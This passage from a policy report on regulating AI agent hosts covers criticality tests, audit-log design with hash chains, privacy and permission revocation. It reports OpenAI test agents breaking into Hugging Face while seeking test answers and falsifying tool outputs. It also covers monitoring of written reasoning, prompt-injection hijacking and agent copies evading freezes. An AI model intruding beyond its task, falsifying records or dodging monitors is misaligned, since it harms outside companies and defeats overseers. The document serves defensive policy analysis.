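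This approach could suit agent hosts better than a new sector would. A host that schedules operations for many hospitals could be a crown jewel whether or not AI becomes its own sector, though none of Andersen's examples was an AI service. CISA may already have a way to designate individual hosts. CyberScoop reported that on 1 July the agency announced ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils that replaces the partnership arrangements the government ended in 2025. Matt Hayden, the former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that the framework also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

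The White House has preferred voluntary cooperation on models. According to the Brennan Center, Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers submit models for up to 30 days of classified government testing. It also sets up an "AI security clearinghouse", where developers and infrastructure operators work together to find and patch software flaws. Neither measure covers what an agent may do once a customer has connected it to a bank account. Trump has since called for an AI czar and an "AI Force". The details were still unclear when *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) set out what such an office should do.

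### What companies will build anyway

Customers want to control their own agents, so hosts have a commercial reason to let them. For this reason, Alan Chan, who also led the work on agent infrastructure described earlier, expects private firms to build most of the controls that users need. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, he lists limited and revocable permissions, previews of an agent's actions, undo functions, and monitoring that flags unauthorised behaviour. These controls would cover a good part of the Lifeboat proposal even if no platform were designated as critical infrastructure.

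He does not expect companies to get every detail right. A host might set default spending limits too high, or hide the undo function for some kinds of action. He compares this to credit cards, where regulation made it easier for customers to dispute fraudulent charges. A consumer-protection rule like that would apply to every host, whether or not it was classed as critical infrastructure.

The incentive weakens when the harm falls on people other than the customer. In Chan's example, several businesses use agents from the same AI company to manage inventory, and an attacker hijacks all of those agents with one prompt injection on a supplier's website. A business choosing an agent has little reason to pay more to protect the others. Chan therefore sees a stronger case for government involvement in shared monitoring, which would pool anonymised data from several companies to detect large failures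 early, and in "circuit breakers" that would temporarily restrict agents in an emergency. Comparable safeguards in finance came only after disasters. The US Securities and Exchange Commission standardised trading halts after the 1987 crash, and Congress created a council to monitor systemic risk after the 2008 financial crisis.

Applying Chan's reasoning to the Lifeboat list separates a customer's power over its own agents from a regulator's power over everyone's. A paper merchant will pay for a button that stops its payment agent, but not for a system that stops it because another company's agent has gone wrong. Each customer would want the other customers' agents frozen before its own.

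Even so, Chan concludes that for now governments should mostly watch. He thinks they are clearly needed in only one area, giving access to official identity checks so that an agent can present a government ID. Otherwise, he recommends that consumer agencies test new agents, that infrastructure agencies find out where essential services use agents, and that standards or regulation follow if private systems fail. He also warns that governments may lack the skill to build such systems and that users may distrust the ones governments build.

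Americans for Responsible Innovation draws the same boundary in its case for government action. Its report grants that AI companies have reasons to defend themselves, but says this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". In the press release *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice adds that voluntary corporate measures should not be AI's only protection. The main disagreement is over timing. Chan would wait for evidence of failure, whereas Pendleton and colleagues argue that fixing problems will become prohibitively costly once AI is embedded in essential services.

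The argument for acting early is stronger for hospitals' fallback plans than for platform features. A host can add a spending limit or a better log in a software update, so a regulator loses little by waiting to see whether the market supplies it. But a hospital that has dismissed the staff who scheduled its operations can't replace them in a week.

### Overlap, rivalry and entrenchment

A new AI sector would overlap with existing ones. Commercial hosts belong to information technology, their hospital customers to healthcare, and their bank customers to financial services. *Critical Risks*, a brief from the Mercatus Center (a market-oriented research institute), accepts that AI could worsen known cyber risks in infrastructure, but calls the present framework "unfit for any AI regulatory task" because nearly anything can count as critical. The US government has tried working through existing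 sectors. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, an October 2023 executive order required each lead agency to assess AI risks in its own sector. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Supporters can answer that dividing the problem among lead agencies by sector hides failures that cross sectors. If one faulty model update disrupts agents at hospitals, banks and water companies on the same morning, each agency sees only the failure in its own sector. That is a good reason for someone to coordinate, but it does not settle how broad a new sector should be. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes the narrower complaint that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre. Designating data centres as critical infrastructure would close that gap, but it would not cover the software that gives agents their permissions.

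There is also no obvious agency to take charge. Kelly and Maksimov call for an "AI-specific" lead agency in their report but don't name one. Maksimov told Johnson that CISA made the most sense, since it already leads eight sectors and is used to problems that cross departments. Hayden predicted a turf war, because every department has to agree on the lead and Treasury and Commerce have become prominent in AI policy. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports one such conflict, between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thinks the Treasury has become too involved. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was absent from the public discussion when the White House promoted the task force in the autumn.

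CISA is also weaker than it was. It has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*), and a nominee for director, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, was not due before the Senate until 19 November. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), CISA never replaced its chief AI officer and did not get initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. In September, the agency was looking for general infrastructure experts rather than sector specialists (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). An official who has to decide within minutes whether to stop a hospital's agents needs to know something about hospitals, though generalists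 may suit a technology that cuts across sectors.

Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper and used to run CISA's risk-management centre, thinks the agency is well placed to lead and expects AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. He told Johnson that the problem is the system they would join, because its sixteen sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

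Another objection is that designation could entrench large firms, because many compliance costs are fixed. If a team that can stop agents at any hour costs €2 million a year, the hypothetical host with 200,000 agents would pay €10 per agent, while a service with 400 agents would pay €5,000. Designated companies would also get threat intelligence and priority for federal help. Kelly and Maksimov want the lead agency to help speed up construction permits too, which would mostly benefit companies that build data centres. Advocates of designation can reply that the market is already concentrated and that regulators can exempt small firms, though an exemption by size would also cover small firms whose agents can do great damage.

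Civil-liberties critics object to the benefits of designation. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say designation would mainly help companies and federal law enforcement exchange information about critics of AI. This prediction is hard to check, but the concern is relevant to agent platforms, whose logs can hold customers' correspondence and payment records. A designation could limit such sharing by specifying which records the government may see and for what purpose.

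These objections are stronger against creating a broad AI sector than against designating a few hosts one by one. To designate individual hosts, a regulator needs a way to choose them.

### Four tests of criticality

Kelly and Maksimov suggest that CISA and the standards institute classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for, which sector uses them, and how they could affect health, safety and security. For agent platforms, four more specific tests are possible: how many essential services depend on the platform, how long those services would need to replace it, what its agents have permission to do, and how many agents share a model or tool.

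Three platforms show how the tests work. The first is the hypothetical host with 200,000 agents and 10,000 customers, including 40 hospitals and 10 water companies, which earns €80 million a year. The second is an agent social network with Moltbook's features and owner. The third is an invented developer service with 12 employees, €2 million in revenue and 400 agents that write and publish code for software companies. One of those companies makes the patient-records program that 300 hospitals use.

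*Dependent services.* The host has 50 essential customers and the social network has none. The developer service has none directly, but 300 hospitals rely on software that its agents can change. A regulator that counted only direct customers would overlook the developer service, and the proposed British critical-supplier power might not cover it for the same reason.

Counting is difficult because a host may not know what its customers use their agents for. The EU's DORA solves this for finance by making banks keep registers of their technology suppliers. If hospitals and utilities kept similar registers of the agents they use, regulators could use them to find the important hosts. This would put into practice Chan's suggestion that infrastructure agencies gather information about agent use.

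The relevant measure of substitution time is the gap between how long a service can manage without the platform and how long it needs to replace it. Suppose a hospital can schedule operations by hand for three days but needs six weeks to rebuild its agents on another host, issue new credentials and test them. An outage would leave 39 days uncovered. Keeping a trained scheduling team or having a standard format for moving agents would shrink the gap. The software companies, by contrast, could go back the next day to publishing updates by hand.

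The *reach of permissions* test measures the worst that agents could do before anyone outside the platform stopped them. If each of the host's agents may pay out €5,000 a day without human approval, together they could misdirect €1 billion a day. With a limit of €50, they could misdirect €10 million. A host could therefore make itself less critical by tightening permissions, which a regulator would want. The developer service's agents may have no payment permissions, but a single update could damage records at 300 hospitals. The Amazon Q incident involved the same kind of reach. The social network's agents have permission only to post, but other agents with wider permissions read the posts, so its database still needs good security.

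*Shared models and tools.* Suppose four hosts each have a 1% chance in a given year that a bad model update disables all their agents. If they use different models and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail that year is 0.01 to the fourth power, or one in 100 million. If they all install the same update to the same model, the chance is 1%. Splitting a large host into four would not reduce this risk, for which the model provider is as responsible as any platform. The same is true of a tool that many hosts use, such as a payment connector.

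A single "critical" label would hide the difference between the developer service and the host. The tests for dependence and substitution measure the damage if a platform stops working, while the tests for permissions and shared components measure the damage if its agents act wrongly. The developer service scores low on the first two and high on the other two, so a regulator could freeze it with little disruption and much benefit. The host scores high on all four. Freezing it might prevent large losses but also close operating theatres, so it needs a fallback plan as well as a way to freeze it.

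Simple cut-offs based on revenue, computing and registrations produce a different ranking from the four tests, as the table shows. The revenue and registration cut-offs are invented. The computing cut-off is the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

| Measure | Host | Social network | Developer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent essential services | 50 directly | None | 300 hospitals, through one customer |
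| Days without cover in an outage | 39 for a hospital | None | None |
| Reach of permissions | €1 billion a day | Posting only | Records software at 300 hospitals |
| Shared model or tool | High if one model serves most agents | Mostly the same agent software, OpenClaw | High, since one update reaches every hospital |
| Revenue over €50 million | Yes | Only if Meta's revenue counts | No |
| Trained a model with over 10²⁵ operations | No | Only if Meta's models count | No |
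| Over 1 million registered agents | No | Yes | No |

A registration threshold would select the least critical of the three. A revenue threshold would cover the host but not the developer service, and would cover the social network only because of who owns it. A threshold based on training computation is useful for identifying model providers, but it would cover none of the three unless Meta's models counted, because a platform can run thousands of agents on a model that another company trained. Simple numerical thresholds do let companies know in advance whether a rule covers them. A regulator could use them to decide who must submit information, and then apply the four tests to decide who gets the heavier duties. It would have to find firms like the developer service through the registers that hospitals and utilities keep.

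### Agents outside the platforms

Even a well-chosen list of hosts would leave out agents that run without a host. The main example is OpenClaw, the open-source program behind most of Moltbook's agents. A user installs it on a laptop or a rented server and sends it instructions through an ordinary chat app. The user either gives it a key to a commercial model service or connects it to a model on their own hardware. Its memory is mostly text files, and users can extend it with packages, called skills, that other people publish. OpenClaw's maintainers can release a safer version, but they can't force anyone to install it or shut down copies that are already running.

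There could be many such agents. In June 2026, Moltbook had 207,000 agents with a verified human owner, slightly more than the hypothetical host has. Many may be inactive and some may run on commercial hosts, but the figure suggests that a rule covering only hosts could miss as many agents as the hypothetical host runs.

The rule would also need to distinguish carefully between renting out servers and hosting agents. A cloud company that rents out an empty server can switch it off but has no control over an agent's identity, memory or permissions. If the company sells OpenClaw preinstalled and manages the agents' accounts, it is acting as a host. The rule could therefore cover only one of two customers who run identical software on identical servers.

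Open-weight models remove another point of control. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that the developer can't withdraw. A platform rule still applies to a host that uses such a model, but a self-hosted agent with an open-weight model on the same machine depends on neither a host nor a model provider. Large models need more memory than most laptops have, so people who want a powerful one often rent servers, and the cloud company can then stop the agent.

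Enforcement is a bigger problem with foreign hosts than legal reach, since NIS2 and the British regulations already cover some of them. A regulator has little power over a host that has no local staff or assets and does not respond to it. If getting a foreign court or ministry to act takes three days, a host as busy as the hypothetical one would complete 864 million agent actions in that time. Domestic companies also run machines abroad, as Amazon does at its data centres in the Emirates. In such cases, an order to the parent company may work better than one to whoever runs the building.

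A customer who expects a freeze could also copy an agent to another host and run it there, since its instructions, memory, tool list and credentials may fit into a few files. If the bank's token works for anyone who holds it, the bank will not notice the change. The first host might then truthfully report that it has frozen the agent while the copy continues to make payments.

Portability still has benefits. Chan worries that companies will build incompatible systems to lock customers in, and a hospital could find a substitute host faster if agents were easy to move. Portability therefore makes each host less critical, but it also makes a freeze easier to evade. Cilluffo and Sellers propose that AI providers warn one another, so that an actor removed from one service cannot continue unnoticed on the next. That would help only among hosts that take part and can recognise the same agent or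 customer.

### Placing the duties elsewhere

Since an agent needs a model, a machine and usually an account on some other service, a government could regulate those who supply them.

Model providers are the easiest group to supervise because there are few of them. Duties imposed on them would cover self-hosted agents that use commercial models. Providers are also best placed to correct a bad model update, because they can withdraw it for every customer at once. But a provider sees only part of what agents do. If the hypothetical host sends all its model calls through one account, the provider may not be able to separate one faulty agent from the other 199,999, and closing the account would stop all of them. The owner of a self-hosted agent can also switch to another provider's model.

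Cloud companies can shut off the servers they rent out, regardless of which model the agents on them use. But they are poorly placed to judge those agents, because they often don't know what a customer's server is doing, and routine inspection would expose every customer's data. Shutting off a server may also stop unrelated work. Pendleton and colleagues warned about society's dependence on a handful of cloud companies in an earlier paper, from January 2024, and they say several large outages have since confirmed this warning. An emergency order to shut down a whole cloud region would deliberately cause such an outage.

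Connected services, such as banks and mail providers, have the widest reach over agents that use accounts. A bank can refuse a token whether the request comes from a large host, a laptop or another country. It can also cap payments or hold unusual ones for approval. Chan expects websites to develop ways of telling agents from people, because they want to block spam and still accept useful agents. But an agent that logs in through a browser with its owner's password looks like the owner, and better agents may get past current bot checks. Each service can also monitor only its own dealings with an agent, so an agent that makes one odd payment through each of fifty banks may look normal to all of them. An agent that breaks into a system needs no credential from its owner. According to Cilluffo and Sellers, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to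 three real companies during testing.

The table shows who could stop an agent in different arrangements, assuming that it uses a credential the connected service can recognise.

| Arrangement | Agent host | Model provider | Cloud company | Connected service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic host, commercial model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the host rents servers | Yes |
| OpenClaw on a laptop, commercial model | No host | Yes | No | Yes |
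| OpenClaw on a laptop, open-weight model | No host | No | No | Yes |
| OpenClaw on a rented server, open-weight model | No host | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign host | If it cooperates | If the model comes from a provider within reach | If the servers belong to a company within reach | Yes, for domestic services |
| Copy moved to a second host | Only the second host | If it can identify the copy | If it can identify the server | Yes, by cancelling the credential |

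Cilluffo and Sellers would put duties on model makers and on the most important users of AI. They want independent evaluation of powerful models, wherever the models come from and whether or not their weights are open. Operators of essential services would need evidence that an AI system works for the task at hand, and would have to be able to carry on if the system fails or someone has to disconnect it. Under such a rule, a hospital would need a fallback plan whether its agents ran on the hypothetical host, a foreign one or its own computers. This deals with outages better than any duty on the platform, but it offers little protection to the host's other 9,950 customers, whose agents could send thousands of wrong payments without any essential service failing.

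For those customers, the host remains the best point of control. A bank can block a payment and a model provider can cut off the next model call, but both actions may leave a task half done, for example with an invoice marked as paid but no money sent. The host can see the whole task and, if it built the system to do so, can stop the agent between steps, save its memory and record which outside actions have already gone through.

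## Audit logs: what they record and what they can prove

A host that can see every step of a task can also record those steps, and the rest of the Lifeboat proposal depends on that record. People need to know which agents did what before they can decide which permission to withdraw, which agents to stop or which payments to reverse. Hosts already keep logs, mostly to help programmers find faults. A regulator, or a customer in a dispute with the host, needs more from a log than a programmer does, because either may have reason to doubt the host's account.

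### What an entry should contain

An invented entry for the payment step of the office manager's task, in which an agent pays the paper supplier's invoice, could look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 110,906,412 of 2 December 2026, 09:14:32 UTC | The order of events |
| Task | Task 7731, step 4 | Which other entries belong to the same job |
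| Agent | Accounts agent 12 | Which instance acted |
| Principal | The firm, through its office manager | On whose behalf it acted |
| Model and version | Model name, version number, version of the standing directions | Which other agents may share a fault |
| Permission used | Bank token 5531, payments up to €500 | Whether the action was within the grant |
| Instruction source | Request from the manager's message; amount and account number from an invoice in an outside email | Whether outside text influenced the action |
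| Action | Pay €412.60 to the account ending 0917 | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment, with its reference number | What happened |
| Reversibility | Bank can recall the payment until 17:00 | Whether there is still time to undo it |

The host can fill in most of these fields from its own systems. The source of an instruction is harder to record because all the text reaches the model in one stream. The host can label where each passage came from, but it can't be certain which passage led the model to an account number. Even so, the labels give an investigator a place to look for prompt injection.

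The host also cannot know by itself whether the bank will reverse a payment. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose that each connected service publish a contract stating the risk and reversibility of the actions it offers. Their system would also issue a signed receipt for every action, identifying the permission and the version of the owner's rules behind the decision. In their example, an agent tries to launch an advertising campaign. Its permission allows this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review, so the receipt records that the agent needs a person's approval. An auditor could later rerun the decision from the same documents. Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported test results, and their design assumes that agents cannot act without going through the system that issues the receipts.

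An audit log needs to record the details of an action as well as its name. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points to a gap in AIMS, a draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action that the agent requested but omit the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient of a payment. An entry that recorded only a successful payment would look the same whether the money reached the supplier or a fraudster. Two standards on AI logging are further along. By late September, an international one had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

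A single log entry rarely explains an incident. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats harm as the result of a whole sequence of actions: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, whom it consulted and where the command ran. The payment in the table looks normal until someone reads the previous entries and finds that the account number came from a forged invoice. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), these links between entries are the most expensive part of a log to record and search at scale.

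Storage itself is cheap. The hypothetical host's agents take 288 million actions a day. At 2 kilobytes per entry, the log grows by 576 gigabytes a day and reaches about 105 terabytes in six months. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much costs about $2,100 a month, which is negligible for a host earning €80 million a year. If the host also keeps the text it sends to the model, at 40 kilobytes per action, six months of logs would take up about 2,200 terabytes. That text is also the most sensitive part of the log, so cost and privacy are both reasons to delete it sooner than the rest.

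### Hash chains

An operator that has made a costly mistake may want to change its log afterwards, and so may an intruder. Hash chains make such changes visible. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256 version. The same data always produce the same value, while changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

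h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)

In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions from a separate machine, the system numbers each log entry in sequence and calculates its hash from that number, the previous hash and the entry's contents. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning and looks for the first mismatch. If someone has changed the €412.60 payment to €41.26, that entry's hash no longer matches, and if they have removed the entry, there is a gap in the numbers.

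An insider who controls the whole log can change one entry and recalculate every hash after it, and the false log will still pass this check. The host should therefore regularly sign its latest hash and send it to an outside party, such as an auditor or a public register. If the insider later rewrites the log, the new chain will not contain the hash that the outside party holds. Because of the signature, the host can't deny having sent that hash.

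The hypothetical host would produce 1,440 signed hashes a day at one per minute, taking up less than 150 kilobytes at roughly 100 bytes each. The host can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last hash, up to 200,000 entries if it signs every minute and 12 million if it signs every hour. A dishonest host could also keep two versions of its log and show each to a different auditor, so auditors need to compare the hashes they hold.

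A chain that matches the outside copy proves that the entries existed, in that order, when the outside party received the hash, and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that the entries were true when the host wrote them, or that the host logged every action.

Zhao gives a short proof of this limit. Suppose an agent makes two approved payments in a month. In a second case, it makes the same two payments and a third that nobody approved, which never enters the log. The entries, signatures and outside hashes are identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the operator's log can never confirm that every payment was approved, however good the cryptography.

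### Logging from outside the agent's process

Whether actions go missing from the log depends largely on which program writes it. If the logging code runs in the agent's process, meaning the same running program with the same memory and permissions, a fault there can drop entries, and an attacker who takes over the process can suppress or falsify them. Alternatively, the recorder can be a separate program that the agent cannot change and that its requests must pass through.

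Most tools use the weaker arrangement. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep a log that only the framework writes. The paper used a language model to assess each framework from its source code, and a second model from another company also found none that qualified. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which supplies policies and audit trails for business agents, has a similar weakness because, as *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out, it runs in the same process as the agents it governs.

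Dai and colleagues also tested how well a hash chain guards against false records. They added one to Aider, a coding assistant, and made the program write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a made-up sentence. The chain passed its own check all 28 times, because a hash chain protects an entry only after the program has written it.

Ordinary software can lose entries without such interference. In one set of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, omitted some of the model's tool calls from the records of 19. Only 33 of the study's 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But nothing in a faulty record shows that it is faulty. When the researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, panels of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the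 clean ones.

A second log, kept outside the framework, worked much better. The researchers used it to record the messages between the framework and the model, then checked each log against the other. In one set of runs with every rule fixed in advance, this check caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were short coding jobs in a laboratory, and the researchers made the alterations themselves. The method should also work for payments, but only if every payment passes through the point where the second log is recorded.

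Other designs try to ensure that the log records every action. *HANSARD* (2026) would place independent recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to memory, and handovers of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so an omission on a monitored channel leaves a visible gap, but *HANSARD* acknowledges that an action through an unmonitored channel does not. *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires the system to write an entry before it lets an action proceed, so the host must stop its agents whenever the log fails. That is probably acceptable for payments, though less so for hospital scheduling. *Bounded Agents* describes the resulting log as complete, but that holds only for actions that go through the system. The host still needs a second entry for each action's result, which it cannot know in advance.

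Moving the log out of the agent's process protects it from the agent, but the host still controls it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs, which can show tampering but still require trust in the operator if the operator runs them. A regulator investigating a host therefore needs at least one record that the host did not write. Connected services usually have one. If a bank lists 41 payments from a firm's agent and the host lists 40, the regulator knows that an entry is missing. For a self-hosted agent, the bank's list may be the only record outside the owner's control.

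Zhao gives an invented example of this kind of comparison. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. To make the claim testable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in a single month and names the policy and the records needed to check it. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one email, the records match across all three logs. For another, the agent logged that the user had clicked to confirm in a chat window, but the permission server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim.

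The firm has lost an hour of the server's log, so nobody can judge an email from that hour. The gateway also lists an email that is missing from the agent's log, even though that log is correctly signed. Because people share the agent's account, it isn't clear who sent the email. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every email in the month.

### Agentverse's logs in early 2026

Agentverse, the smaller host described earlier, had little of this when Dey and Viradecha audited it. They reviewed some 204 documented functions of the platform's programming interface and identified 62 missing capabilities, several of which concern logs. A developer could get an agent's latest entries only by requesting them repeatedly. The platform kept a rolling window, so old entries disappeared as new ones arrived. Developers could not search a log or trace a task through the system. To see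 what an agent had done, they had to scan for messages that the agent's own code had written.

Dey and Viradecha also found no permanent record of agents' actions and no cryptographic proof linking an action to the agent behind it. The lack of proof is surprising, because every agent on Agentverse has an identity derived from a cryptographic key, and a host could use such keys to sign actions. Storing secrets by account makes attribution harder still, because when several agents use the same key for an outside service, that service's log can't show which agent acted either.

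Dey and Viradecha rate the missing audit trail as a medium-severity gap, below the shared secrets. That ranking makes sense for developers who want to build reliable agents, but the gap would matter more than almost any other on the list to a regulator asking in June about a payment made in March, because the log entries might no longer exist. The platform was changing quickly at the time and may have closed some of these gaps since.

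### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test of its models' hacking ability, and the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Each company had records of only part of what happened, and they took a week to put the parts together. The chronology below follows Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published in August.

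| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity; staff trace it to the test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | | A second alert leads staff to take an internal service offline |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of its production systems | |
| 16 July | Announces that it has detected and stopped an intrusion by AI agents, using an unknown model | |
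| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | A new alert concerns activity in its own systems, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two credentials that OpenAI found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Tells the public |

Hugging Face found the intrusion with an AI system that sorts its security data and connects weak signals. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in-house. A regulator using a commercial AI service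 to read a host's logs could have its requests blocked too.

OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the August report, however, the alert that led to the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI at first had no indication that the two were connected. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

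The companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by matching credentials. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Hugging Face could work out what the intruder had done without knowing who ran it, and OpenAI could identify its agents but didn't know what they had done to Hugging Face.

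The reconstruction depended partly on luck. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had been using. It compared these with its own platform logs to produce a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The last of those actions came seven days before the companies made the connection, a period in which the hypothetical host's agents would take about 2 billion actions.

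If every request carried a standard identifier naming the agent and its host, such a search would be shorter when the agent uses its normal channels. An agent that breaks into a system would probably not present one, so investigators would still have to compare credentials, addresses and times, and they would need a quick way to ask other companies for these records.

The incident also tested whether the records could be trusted. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found falsified tool outputs in over 7% of the transcripts studied, but no successful edits to the underlying source logs. OpenAI likewise says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately read. The logs were therefore intact but contained some false outputs, which a hash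 chain would not have prevented or detected.

Some of the evidence came from the reasoning that models write out before they act. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Written reasoning may become a less reliable record if models learn to solve hard problems without it, or to control what they reveal in it. This would affect logs that mainly record actions and results less than logs that depend on models' explanations of themselves.

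### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must record events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it once it is in use. Both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

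An amending regulation of July 2026 enacted the postponement described earlier. According to Zhao, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes hiring and credit scoring as well as the safety components discussed earlier. On the hypothetical host, an agent that ranks job applicants would therefore need a compliant log, but one that pays invoices would not. The host would probably find it simpler to log both the same way.

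The act does not require hash chains or a second record that the operator doesn't write. Zhao criticizes Article 12 for calling for recording without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A log written entirely inside the agent's process might satisfy the article. The European logging standard may close part of this gap, and a rule for critical agent platforms could close the rest by requiring hosts to compare their logs regularly with those of banks and other connected services.

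### Privacy, erasure and trade secrets

A log detailed enough to explain a payment also contains names, account numbers and correspondence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep only the personal data they need, for as long as they need it, and often lets people have their data erased. It makes exceptions for data that an organisation must process under a legal obligation or needs for legal claims. The legal-obligation exception gives operators of high-risk systems a good reason to keep the mandatory logs for six months. A host has a weaker case for keeping an invoice agent's log that long, because the AI Act doesn't require it. A critical-infrastructure law that required such logs would also give hosts a legal ground for keeping them.

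Erasure also creates a technical problem, because deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing personal details outside the chain in encrypted form. The entry includes only a hash of those details, along with the decision to allow or deny the action. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted details, marks the entry and adds a record of the erasure to the chain. The chain still passes its check. For example, an auditor could then confirm that the agent made an authorised payment at 09:14, but could no longer identify the recipient.

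Hashing alone does not protect short pieces of data well. A ten-digit phone number has only 10 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the match. The host can prevent this if it adds a long random number to the details before hashing them, and later erases both the number and the details. The entry may also still contain the name or account of the person who approved the payment, which is personal data.

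Businesses also have reasons to resist detailed logs. Logs covering 10,000 customers would show each customer's suppliers, the prices it pays them, and the instructions it has written for its agents. These logs would be an obvious target for thieves, as Moltbook's exposed database showed on a smaller scale. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets they obtain, but this does little for a firm whose prices have already leaked.

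Tiered access would reduce how much anyone sees. In routine supervision, a regulator might receive only totals and signed hashes. An investigator of a specific incident could see which agents acted, when, with which model and permissions, and with what result. Reading the messages or payment details would need separate approval for each group of entries, and the system would log every viewing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists compatible measures, including encryption of selected fields, access limited to a stated purpose, and managed retention. It adds that logs investigators must piece together from several organisations still need more detailed rules.

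Extra approvals could slow the response to an emergency, but an official deciding which agents to stop mostly needs to know which ones share a model version, a tool or a permission. The official can get that from the middle tier without reading anyone's correspondence.

Keeping a second record outside the host adds a privacy risk, because it puts some of the same data in another place. Zhao recommends that the second record hold only the fields needed for the check, with limits on access and retention. For payments, the added risk is small because the host and the bank can compare times, amounts and reference numbers, which the bank already holds.

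## Revoking an agent's permissions

A log may show that an agent paid a forged invoice with bank token 5531, but the token keeps working until someone revokes it. Revocation can end the agent's access to the bank while leaving its access to the mailbox, and the agent keeps running. How quickly the revocation takes effect depends on how the bank checks its tokens, and how far it extends depends on whether the agent has passed its access on to other agents.

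### From consent to withdrawal

Most online services let outside software into an account through OAuth, a family of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force. When the office manager connects the firm's bank account, the platform sends the manager to the bank's own page to log in and approve payments of up to €500, so the platform never sees the password. The bank then gives the platform two tokens. The platform sends the access token, which usually expires soon, with every payment request. The refresh token lasts longer, and the platform uses it only to get new access tokens.

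At each payment, the bank checks that the access token is genuine and current and that it covers the amount. The bank often can't tell whether the manager or an agent is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends tokens that name both the person who gave the permission and the agent that uses it. The bank could then cut off one of the firm's agents without affecting the manager or the other agents. South also expects people to approve requests by reflex once they face thousands of them, so many agents will hold permissions that nobody really considered.

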